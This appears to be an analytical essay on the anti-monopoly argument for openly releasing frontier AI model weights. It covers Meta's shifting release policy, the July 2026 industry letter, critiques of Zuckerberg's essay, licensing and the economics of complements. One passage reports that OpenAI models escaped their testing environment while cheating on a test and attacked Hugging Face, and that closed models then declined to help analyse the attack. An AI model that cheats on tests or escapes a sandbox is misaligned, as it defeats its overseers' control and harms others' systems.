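# The anti-monopoly argument for releasing frontier AI model weights openly

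## Open weights, closed models and kinds of dominance

The anti-monopoly argument for open weights holds that the companies building the most advanced AI models should let anyone download them, because wide distribution keeps any one company or state from dominating the technology. Meta has been its most prominent corporate advocate, and many people in the open-source software movement also make it. Critics reply that a few firms would still have the computing power and staff that make a model valuable, that nobody can recall a model after release, and that criminals and hostile states can download it too. People on both sides use "open" and "monopoly" in several senses, which explains some of their disagreements.

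### Weights, training and use

A modern AI model is a neural network, in which a very large number of simple processing units, arranged in layers, pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, the model works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The final weights are a long list of numbers that holds what the model has learned. Anyone who has that list, a description of how the units connect and suitable hardware can run the model.

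Most of the expense of developing an AI model comes in pre-training, when developers feed it billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, costs much less. It is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, such as reading radiological images, or changes its behavior, for instance so that it refuses dangerous requests. A person who obtains the finished weights can skip pre-training and go straight to fine-tuning.

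A model's training compute is the computing work that goes into producing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final run, which produces the named model, takes up less than half of companies' research computing. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that the companies never release. Publishing a model's weights shares the result of this work but few of the lessons learned from it.

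Running a trained model, known as inference, takes computing power every time someone asks it a question. The total grows with the number of users, and the amount per question has also grown because newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A company that publishes weights gives away the product of its training compute, but people who download them still need computing power to run the model.

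Abilities can also pass from one model to another even when no weights are released. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate the answers. The method needs only the teacher's outputs, so a rival can distill a model through the same paid service that ordinary customers use. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists distillation among the ways a capability leaks out of a company that withholds its weights, along with theft, access through intermediaries and comparable releases by competitors. Distillation is easier when the teacher's weights are public, because no provider meters the questions or closes the account.

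### What a download allows

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer or its partners. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes the user as entering text through an interface and getting back text produced by a hidden procedure. Some closed models are available only through an app. Others have an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's own software sends requests, and a few developers also let API customers fine-tune the model.

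An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, so medical or legal records never go to another company. They can also inspect the weights, which an API does not allow. Some research on what happens inside a model requires this direct access, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Users can fine-tune the model without asking permission, perhaps for a language with too few speakers to interest a commercial developer. Where the license permits, a cloud company can host the model and sell access in competition with its developer. Hosting probably matters most to the anti-monopoly argument, because it lets people without suitable hardware choose among several sellers of the same model.

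Two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, the closed GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, show the difference in practice. In June 2026, OpenAI told customers that it would shut down GPT-5 and any fine-tuned versions of it on December 11, 2026. It had stopped accepting new organizations on its self-serve fine-tuning platform in May, and existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs there from January 6, 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal reasons require it to act faster. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for longer, but OpenAI sets the retirement date. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss-120b can keep running and fine-tuning that copy for as long as they have working hardware.

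A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, cap the number of requests, cut off a customer, update safeguards and withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats these powers as safety tools, which they are, but they also make customers dependent on the developer. The developer can cut off a competitor by the same means it uses to cut off a criminal. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither to anyone running a downloaded copy. Much of the dispute about open weights is over whether protecting competitors from being cut off is worth losing the ability to cut off criminals.

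A group that has a model's weights may still be unable to use them. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. In a formal model of release, Commey separates the date the weights appear from the date a given group can use them. His example is Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A hospital or small government gains effective access only when it can also obtain the hardware or find someone willing to host the model.

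### Open-weight and open-source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The term has a stricter meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition for software, has also written one for AI. It released version 1.0 in October 2024 and plans workshops to explore possible revisions, as it announced in *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*.

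Under this definition an AI system is open source if people are free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the materials, so the developer has to supply three things:

- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed the data;
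- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last requirement is the contentious one. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that it does not require the data themselves. A developer who cannot share some of the data, perhaps for privacy or copyright reasons, may describe them instead. Some critics think this is too lenient because they see data as roughly equivalent to a program's source code. The definition also covers weights on their own, so a company that publishes "open source weights" must include the data information and the code behind them.

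Hardly any prominent release meets the definition. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data information the definition requires. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and described its training methods, but did not release the training data. Meta's Llama models also carry license restrictions. A Swiss public consortium has released a fully open national model, with its weights, data and training code, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published several fully open models. Smith and colleagues note that such projects usually get less attention and use than the large corporate models.

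How much this matters depends on the purpose of openness. Weights alone are enough for a cloud company to host a model and undercut its developer, but not to rebuild the model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes an organization that relies on fine-tuning one outside developer's successive releases. The organization can keep the version it has and train it further, but it cannot change the original data mix, pre-training objective or architecture, and if the developer stops publishing, it has no newer release to build on. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) raises a related worry that the original developer's choices become everyone else's defaults. About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, account for nearly half of all downloads there. So a market full of open-weight models may still depend on a handful of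 developers for its next generation. Releasing the complete training recipe would ease this dependence only for those who could afford to use it, which at the frontier (the highest level of general capability at a given date) means spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Three meanings of monopoly

Strictly, a monopoly is a market with one seller. In the debate over open weights, the word covers at least three kinds of dominance, and releasing a model's weights can weaken one without changing another.

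Market power is the kind of dominance that competition authorities deal with. The OECD's *The evolving concept of market power in the digital economy* (2022) defines it as a firm's ability to keep its prices above the competitive level, or its quality below it. A large share of sales may be a sign of market power but is not the same thing. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' API usage. Those providers would have little room to raise prices if the enterprises could switch to an equally good model in an afternoon, but much more if switching meant rebuilding their software.

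Suppose a company sells access to one model and keeps a stronger one for its own staff. A rival then publishes the weights of a model as good as the one on sale. Cloud companies host it, and the price of that level of ability falls. The first company has lost market power, but it is still the only one with the stronger model.

A developer can have exclusive possession of a capability without selling anything. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, raises this concern about weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and breaking into computer systems. A chief executive or senior official could claim sole use of the best systems on grounds of security, and outsiders might not know what those systems can do.

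Exclusive access to a model is usually temporary because others catch up. In Commey's model, a group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the probability that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Commey assumes, for illustration, a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal or distill, and 0.70 for the many people who defend ordinary computer systems. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. An immediate release that everyone could use would bring both figures to zero, and would therefore do more for the defenders. Nobody has measured these rates, but with other values release would still add most to whoever would have waited longest, which includes petty criminals as well as hospital technicians. Release narrows the gap between strong and weak actors while raising the total capability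 in circulation.

A company can lose exclusive possession of a capability and still keep its market power. Suppose someone openly releases the weights of a model that finds software flaws as well as the best closed model. A hospital's technicians can now use it to check their own systems. But the hospital may keep paying the closed provider's price for the model that writes up patient notes, because that provider bundles in the certifications and privacy terms that health regulators expect. Mozilla, which advocates open models, lists this sort of ready-made compliance among the areas where closed services still lead.

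Political or military power is the ability to compel people by law, force or the threat of either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the dangers of very rapid AI progress, lists military power grabs and economic concentration as separate routes to an extreme concentration of power. These routes can combine. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that large economies of scale may push the AI industry towards a few firms, and that this concentration could lead to a much broader accumulation of power as AI becomes more capable.

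Open weights can reduce a modest kind of political power. If a government's ministries run on a foreign company's closed model, the company, or the state it answers to, could switch the service off in a dispute. That threat is much weaker if the ministries run a downloaded model on their own machines, though the foreign company may still have the best model in the world and charge what it likes for it.

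Open weights would not by themselves stop one person from taking sole command of an army. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials willing to obey, and Forethought mainly fears that AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. The danger is greater if a single project is far ahead, but Forethought considers it serious even if several companies have similar capabilities. Even if every citizen had the same model as the head of state, the head of state might be the only one with armed robots to run it on. A ruler can also fine-tune published weights for obedience, just as a hospital can fine-tune them for radiology.

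## The argument as Meta and open-source advocates make it

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, was publishing model weights to reduce a few companies' control over AI before Meta took up the cause. By its own account, it began in July 2020 as an online chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI had not released. Biderman, speaking for the group at a US Senate forum, said its founders believed that withholding GPT-3 had stifled innovation, especially research into what such models could do and where they went wrong. Over two years the group released three models, each the world's largest open-source language model at the time.

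EleutherAI made an early defense of open release in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, pointing out that many well-funded organizations were already acquiring comparable systems. It expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to do more than 99% of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. On this view, withholding the weights mostly handicaps everyone else. Later advocates make the same core argument that powerful organizations will have advanced AI in any case, so a release decision mainly affects whether other people have it too.

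Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, brought the argument to a much larger audience in July 2024 with a public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*, quotes his hope of ensuring "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Zuckerberg also had a business reason, since Meta had built its services on Apple's closed platform and he did not want a rival to control the AI that Meta depended on. He also argued in 2024 that if AI was widely deployed, large actors could hold small malicious ones in check. By 2026 he went much further and wanted individuals to hold large institutions in check as well.

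### The industry letter of July 2026

Two years later, advocates of open weights were worried about federal restrictions. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had released Kimi K3, which The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* called the most powerful open-weight model in the world. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the White House in protest. On July 24, the next day, 25 companies and organizations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Mozilla later reported that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

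OpenAI, Google and SpaceX did not sign the letter on the first day. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By August 3, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 names, including SpaceX, Amazon and EleutherAI. Anthropic, Apple and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) were not listed. Ai2 had published its own statement, *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), on July 24. It agreed that open weights reduce dependence on any single provider and also argued for releasing training data and code.

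Signing did not commit anyone to releasing model weights. The signatories asked the government to leave open models alone, expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, and avoid treating all distillation as theft. OpenAI and Google could support all of this while continuing to sell mostly closed models. Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia, for example, benefits from any model that increases demand for its chips, whoever owns the weights. These interests make the number of signatures poor evidence for the argument, though they don't make the argument wrong.

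Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied for the company three days after the letter appeared. He denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and said he agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic thus concedes much of the economic case, and its objections mostly concern the dangers of release.

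### Competition, mutual checks and points of failure

Advocates tend to present three arguments as one, though each can succeed or fail separately. The most familiar is about competition. Cloud companies that host the same open model compete mainly on price and service, so makers of closed models have to match a low price or offer something clearly better. A company that builds its software on the open model can change hosts and keep any improvements it makes by fine-tuning. The signatories of the industry letter expect this competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications, and to keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

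Hugging Face makes a similar case to businesses. It reported in the spring that organizations relying only on closed systems often pay more and have less freedom to customize (Hugging Face, 2026). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, discussed why he considers competition essential to the industry's future in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to work at Meta, believes the history of computing supports his case for open models. In a keynote at a United Nations conference on open source, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he recalled that in the late 1990s anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. A few years later, cheap standard hardware running open-source software had wiped these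 products out, and he expects the same to happen in AI.

The comparison with open-source operating systems is weak because programmers with ordinary computers could improve those systems and share the results, but hardly any of them could afford to train a new frontier model. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, notes that people who have an open-weight model today can use it but cannot become a frontier lab. LeCun partly agrees. In AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), which announces an effort by institutions in several countries to train a model together, he complains about open-weight models: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

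Mozilla has also been cautious about this, although it began by challenging one company's dominance of web browsers. In 2024 it welcomed a report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* acknowledges that open-weight models alone are not enough to produce lasting competition, but holds that openness can help.

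Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Zuckerberg published on August 10, 2026, mainly makes a second argument, that many holders of advanced AI will check one another. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, will arrive within a few years. He thinks the single, reliably good system that many people worried about superintelligence hope to build cannot exist, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to put some of those values above others. He would rather give as many people and businesses as possible their own AI agents, each aligned to its user's goals. The users would then compete with and restrain one another, as people do in an economy, and several leading laboratories with differing models would restrain one another too. He thinks the most dangerous course is for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

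Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a less futuristic version of the argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He accepts that many leaders of the top laboratories are thoughtful people, but says that "good intentions are not a governance system". He fears that a company controlling access to the most advanced AI will come to see itself as the technology's governor. He thinks a few organizations' incentives are moving the industry this way, though nobody planned it.

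Critics doubt that competing powers will restrain each other unless someone sets rules. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that democratic checks depend on constitutions, courts and enforceable rights, and that competing interests can also collude or enter an arms race. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, makes the point by describing a television series in which one royal house imposes a brutal peace when it controls all the dragons, and two factions fight a ruinous civil war when both have them. Newton's larger complaint is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds AI, when nobody can yet reliably control the systems themselves.

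These objections weaken the claim that wide distribution is sufficient more than the claim that it helps. It can still help because courts and legislatures can restrain a powerful company more easily if they do not depend on its AI. But the democratic institutions Zuckerberg cites as an example work partly because competitors have agreed not to use force, and releasing weights does not help secure such an agreement.

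The remaining argument is about single points of failure. The signatories of the industry letter warn that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, that attackers can breach its developer, and that relying on a few such models magnifies the damage. A provider can also refuse service, or a government can force it to. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports LeCun saying that many companies are wary of models that political decisions could switch off. By then, American export controls had affected two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

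Hugging Face also met a refusal in July 2026, when commercial closed models declined on security grounds to analyze the records of an attack on its systems. The company used open models that it could run itself instead. According to Axios, the attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped their testing environment while trying to cheat on a test. The incident is good evidence that a model under the user's own control can be valuable in an emergency, but that model need not be the best available, and the incident has little to do with whether closed providers charge too much.

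LeCun extends the worry about dependence to culture and politics. He told the UN conference that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. Every assistant has biases, so he thinks a society needs a wide choice of them, just as it needs a varied press. Most countries cannot afford to build a leading model, but they could fine-tune an open one to suit their languages and values.

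Early results from LeCun's own project suggest that this may be difficult. The AI Alliance announced in September 2026 that further training on culturally grounded material had changed how a model answered surveys about values but had not significantly changed its behavior in open-ended use. If that result holds up, a country could have an assistant whose survey answers reflect local values but which otherwise behaves much as its original developer left it. Open weights would still protect the country from being cut off, but would do less to free it from the developer's outlook. A flaw in a very popular open model would also affect everyone who had built on it.

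### The lawyer, the hacker and the business

Zuckerberg's essay relies heavily on three thought experiments. In the first, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects that justice would be fairer and quicker than it is now. In the second, someone with the only superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but universal access would make every system safer. In the third, a single business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but an economy in which everyone had it would be more dynamic and more broadly prosperous.

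Each of Zuckerberg's examples compares today with two possible worlds. He is convincing about the first, where only one party has superintelligence, because that party would have an advantage unrelated to whether it deserved to win. He doesn't give enough support for his claim about the second, where everyone has superintelligence.

A simple model of a contest shows the difficulty. Suppose a side that puts in effort *x* against an opponent's effort *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), and that a superintelligent lawyer multiplies a side's effort by nine. If two people are equally matched and only one has the lawyer, that person's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%. If both have it, the chance returns to 50%. But if one side starts with nine times the other's resources, it wins 90% of the time whether both sides have the lawyer or neither does. In this model, giving everyone the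 lawyer removes the unfairness that a monopoly would create but doesn't reduce the unfairness that already existed.

Zuckerberg's prediction of fairer courts depends on extra effort no longer mattering beyond some point. That might happen in a small case. There are only so many arguments about a tenant's deposit, and once both sides have found them all, a rich landlord gains little by paying for more. A good free lawyer could put a tenant who now has none on a more equal footing. A commercial dispute involving millions of documents is different, because each additional hour of computing may turn up something useful. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, expects both sides to overwhelm each other with motions and demands for evidence, which would make lawsuits more expensive without changing who wins.

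Equal access therefore doesn't guarantee equal use, even under Zuckerberg's own plan. Meta would give everyone a free version and auction additional computing power. He says this would guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But bids depend on wealth as well as need. In an example from Serious Insights, a rich company that wants to train an advertising system outbids a researcher who works on a rare disease. Daly adds that there would be nothing to auction if intelligence became truly abundant.

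Publishing weights would not remove this inequality either, because two people who download the same file may be able to do very different things with it. *Beyond Release* (2025) examines what people need after a developer has published a model, and groups these needs under resources, technical usability and usefulness. Resources include the computing infrastructure needed to serve the weights.

The cybersecurity example supports Zuckerberg's case better, because the two sides' efforts don't just cancel out. When a defender finds and repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it again. If defenders everywhere used superintelligence, so few flaws might remain that even a very capable attacker would find little to exploit, and Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. But somebody has to install the repairs. A hospital might have access to the same model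 as a criminal gang and still run an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software. Unless the hospital deals with every such weakness, the gang needs to find only one. Zuckerberg also relies on defenders having more computing power than attackers, which would be another inequality of use, though a welcome one.

If superintelligence were shared, no company could win just by having a better model. Companies would compete instead on what they did not share, such as their customers, data, capital and computing power. Zuckerberg hopes that small groups of people with AI agents will be able to run sizable companies. If so, many newcomers could challenge established firms. But his example is equally consistent with established firms keeping their lead, because they could afford to run more agents.

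None of the thought experiments strictly requires open weights. A closed provider that sold the same lawyer to everyone would also fit the description. Open-source models are a smaller part of Zuckerberg's plan. He promises to resume releasing some of them, but devotes much of the essay to the agents that Meta intends to provide. Daly compares this form of distribution to giving everyone "a terminal connected to the king's computer". Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt similarly warn in the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* that people could gain new abilities from Meta while Meta gained power over them.

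Open weights are a partial answer to these critics. A company can withdraw access to a model it hosts, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. This is why open weights appeal to Alexander, who describes them as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. He thinks they could make the difference between people living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". On this point the case for publishing weights is stronger than the case for Meta's hosted agents.

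### The premises

Laid out in full, the anti-monopoly argument has six premises:

1. Developers keep releasing the weights of new models.
2. The released models are close to the best in existence.
3. The people who receive them can run and adapt them.
4. The rivalry that results limits what dominant firms can do.
5. It also limits what states can do.
6. The costs of release are smaller than the harm it prevents.

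Advocates conclude from these premises that developers should publish the weights of advanced models and that governments should let them. The industry letter defends only the second claim. Someone could oppose a ban on publishing weights, perhaps because it would be hard to enforce or would mainly protect American companies from competition, and still think a particular developer should keep a particular model closed.

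All three versions of the argument hold only if releasing weights openly does less harm than it prevents, but they rely on different forms of the other premises.

| Premise | Competition | Mutual checks | Single points of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases continue | Yes, or customers drift back to closed models | Yes, or the holders of closed models pull ahead | Only often enough to keep the backup useful |
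| Released models are near the best | Near the best models on sale | Near the best models anywhere, including unreleased ones | Good enough for essential work |
| Recipients can use them | A few competing hosts may be enough | Many people must use them on a comparable scale | Organizations that cannot risk an interruption must have somewhere to run them |
| Rivalry limits firms | Yes | Yes | No, an alternative supply is enough |
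| Rivalry limits states | No | Yes | Only a state's ability to cut off service |

The version based on mutual checks, which Zuckerberg relies on most, requires by far the most capable open models. Cheap open models would do little to restrain a laboratory that held a much stronger model in secret. Protection against single points of failure requires the least capability, since a ministry that can switch to a mediocre model during a dispute with its supplier is better off than one with no alternative.

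People also disagree about which harms to count. Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he was more worried about centralization than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. LeCun thinks warnings about AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons are greatly overstated, and compares restrictions on access to a fifteenth-century attempt to limit the printing press. Others in the industry count the rivalry itself as a harm. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 28, 2026 statement in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to develop ways of pacing AI development. They were concerned about intense competitive pressure at a time when AI was speeding up AI research. Platformer noted that the signatories included Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research.

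How much harm release prevents is just as hard to determine, because it depends on what would happen otherwise. Zuckerberg mostly compares wide distribution with control by a few institutions. Daly calls this a false choice and lists other measures, including independent audits, liability for harmful products and public funding for research. Releasing weights prevents less harm than Zuckerberg supposes if such measures would restrain dominant companies anyway, but more if governments are unlikely to adopt them or the companies are powerful enough to block them.

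## Why companies release weights and when they stop

The anti-monopoly argument depends on developers continuing to release the weights of new models, although nothing obliges them to do so. Meta is a useful test case because it has made the argument and has repeatedly had to decide whether to release its own weights. Since 2023 it has released the weights of its models, stopped doing so, and then released some while withholding those of its strongest models.

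### Meta's releases from 2023 to 2026

Meta announced the first Llama model in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it approved, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 under a license that let most businesses use it for free, though the few companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, along with Zuckerberg's open letter, and Llama 4 in April 2025.

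Llama 4 was a setback for Meta. Critics alleged that its training data included answers to benchmark tests, and Meta then reorganized its AI laboratories, as *Life After Llama* recounts. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data. It made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and offered recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On July 30 Zuckerberg wrote in a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns.

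Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganized laboratories, on April 8, 2026. It offered the model through its own applications and an API but did not release the weights. This worried developers who had built projects on Llama. They still had the Llama weights, but no newer Meta model to download.

Meta reversed course again within months. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) reported that on August 5 Meta launched a coding agent that ran on a new version, Muse Spark 1.2. Five days later, on the day Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from a Muse model and small enough to run locally. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it came with the standard Apache 2.0 software license, which allows almost any commercial use. Wang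 also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the change to demand, since the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control of their models.

Meta kept Wang's promise on October 15 by releasing Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta gave it extra safety training because people would be running it without the company's other safeguards. By the time of the release, customers had been using Muse Spark 1.2 for ten weeks, and Meta had already released version 1.3.

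Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and an even stronger variant, Muse Wonder Full. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Faridi (2026) reports in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* that the company hopes the model will bring in subscription income outside advertising. So Meta now gives away a model it has already sold for a while and charges for the stronger one.

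### The license for Muse Spark Open

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Lambert (2026) details these terms in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. A company that deploys the model needs a separate license from Meta if it makes more than $20 million a month across its entire business. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. The license permits internal research and applications.

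These terms are generous to small companies, which can download the weights, adapt them and sell a product without paying Meta. But $20 million a month is only $240 million a year, and all of a company's revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. The new threshold therefore covers many mid-sized businesses that might want to put the model in a product, whereas the old Llama threshold kept out only a few rival platforms.

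A cloud company that hosts Muse Spark Open can freely undercut Meta's own API while it is small. Once its revenue passes the threshold, it has to negotiate with Meta, which can set a price or refuse. Several small hosts could still put pressure on Meta together, but none could grow large without its agreement. Lambert explains that other prominent developers of open models have adopted similar thresholds to claim a share of the revenue when someone else sells access.

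Because the terms also cover outputs, Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether anyone can safely use Muse Spark Open to generate training data. If a company distilled it to train a competing model, Meta's conditions might apply to the new model.

The terms may matter less in practice. No court has tested the license, and Lambert expects many people to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Hardly anyone complied with the similar labeling rule for Llama. But the large companies that are most likely to challenge Meta have the most to lose in a lawsuit. Those that already offer the model may have negotiated terms. Meta lists seven platforms that sold access to the model on the first day, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer the weights for download.

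### Making a complement cheap

In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), programmer and entrepreneur Joel Spolsky gave a well-known explanation of why companies pay for things they give away. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and gasoline. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go there and hotels can charge more. A hotel owner therefore wants flights to be as cheap as possible, which happens when many airlines sell much the same thing. Spolsky advises companies to turn their products' complements into commodities.

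His examples include Microsoft's deal with IBM in the early days of the personal computer. Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to others. Hundreds of manufacturers then made compatible computers, competition drove down the price, and every computer needed an operating system. Buyers got cheap hardware, and Microsoft became one of the most powerful companies in the world. This precedent is awkward for the anti-monopoly argument because competition among computer makers didn't prevent a monopoly in operating systems and even helped to fund it.

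The industry letter of July 2026, hosted on Nvidia's website, begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that companies had to keep tight control of their code. Large companies later spent heavily on open-source software, and Spolsky thought they did so because it was good for business. IBM, for instance, was becoming a consulting company, and customers who spent less on software could spend more on consultants.

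Meta fitted this pattern while it earned its money from advertising. AI models complement that business by helping Meta rank posts, place ads and fill its applications with content, so it gains if good models are cheap and loses if a competitor can charge it for them. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. But Meta has sold access to Muse models since April 2026, and Muse Wonder is supposed to attract subscribers. Meta now has a reason to keep model prices up, because models are also a product it sells.

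Meta's shift from Llama to Muse is roughly what Spolsky's theory would predict, but it doesn't prove the theory, because safety may have been a real concern. Meta also had less to lose from releasing weights when its models were behind, since few customers would have paid extra for them.

Nvidia has a more durable interest in open models. They add to demand for its chips and give it customers besides the few large laboratories, which can bargain hard or design their own chips. But software that runs on any chip also makes chips interchangeable. Spolsky mocked Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, for promoting a programming language that let software run on any company's computers. Meta has optimized Muse Spark Open for chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia. Nvidia gains from open models only as long as people prefer to run them on its hardware.

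Cloud companies sell computing by the hour and can host an open model without paying to develop it. Hosting open models is nearly the whole business of smaller companies such as Together AI and Fireworks. The largest cloud companies can also profit from open models, but they benefit when closed models sell at high prices, because Google sells its own and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic.

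Among the Chinese laboratories, Alibaba has the clearest complementary product to sell, since it releases the weights of its Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud. Developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen by August 2026. Laboratories without a large cloud business, such as Moonshot, have less to sell alongside a free model. For them, open weights may mainly be a way into foreign markets, where customers might hesitate to send data to a Chinese company's servers. Some now also seek revenue from their licenses. If that brings in too little, they will face Meta's choice between giving away their best model and selling it, though the Chinese government's wishes may also influence what they do.

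### A model of openness and customer loyalty

The complement strategy explains why a company might give a model away but not how much it would hold back to keep its customers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which they revised in November 2026, study that question with a mathematical model. It has two periods and three companies:

- An incumbent developer is the only supplier in the first period. It chooses a fee and a level of openness.
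- A deployer pays the fee, adapts the incumbent's model and offers users an application.
- An entrant offers a competing model in the second period, and the deployer chooses between the two.

Openness, written η, covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and license terms. It runs from zero to some maximum. The deployer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the developer a fee w. Use is equal to the quality of the application, Q, which the deployer can raise by putting more work into adaptation. Its profit in the first period is

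(θ − w₁)Q₁ − cQ₁²/(1 + η₁),

where c sets how expensive adaptation is. The deployer makes the most money by choosing

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁)/(2c).

A lower fee and greater openness both lead to a better application that people use more.

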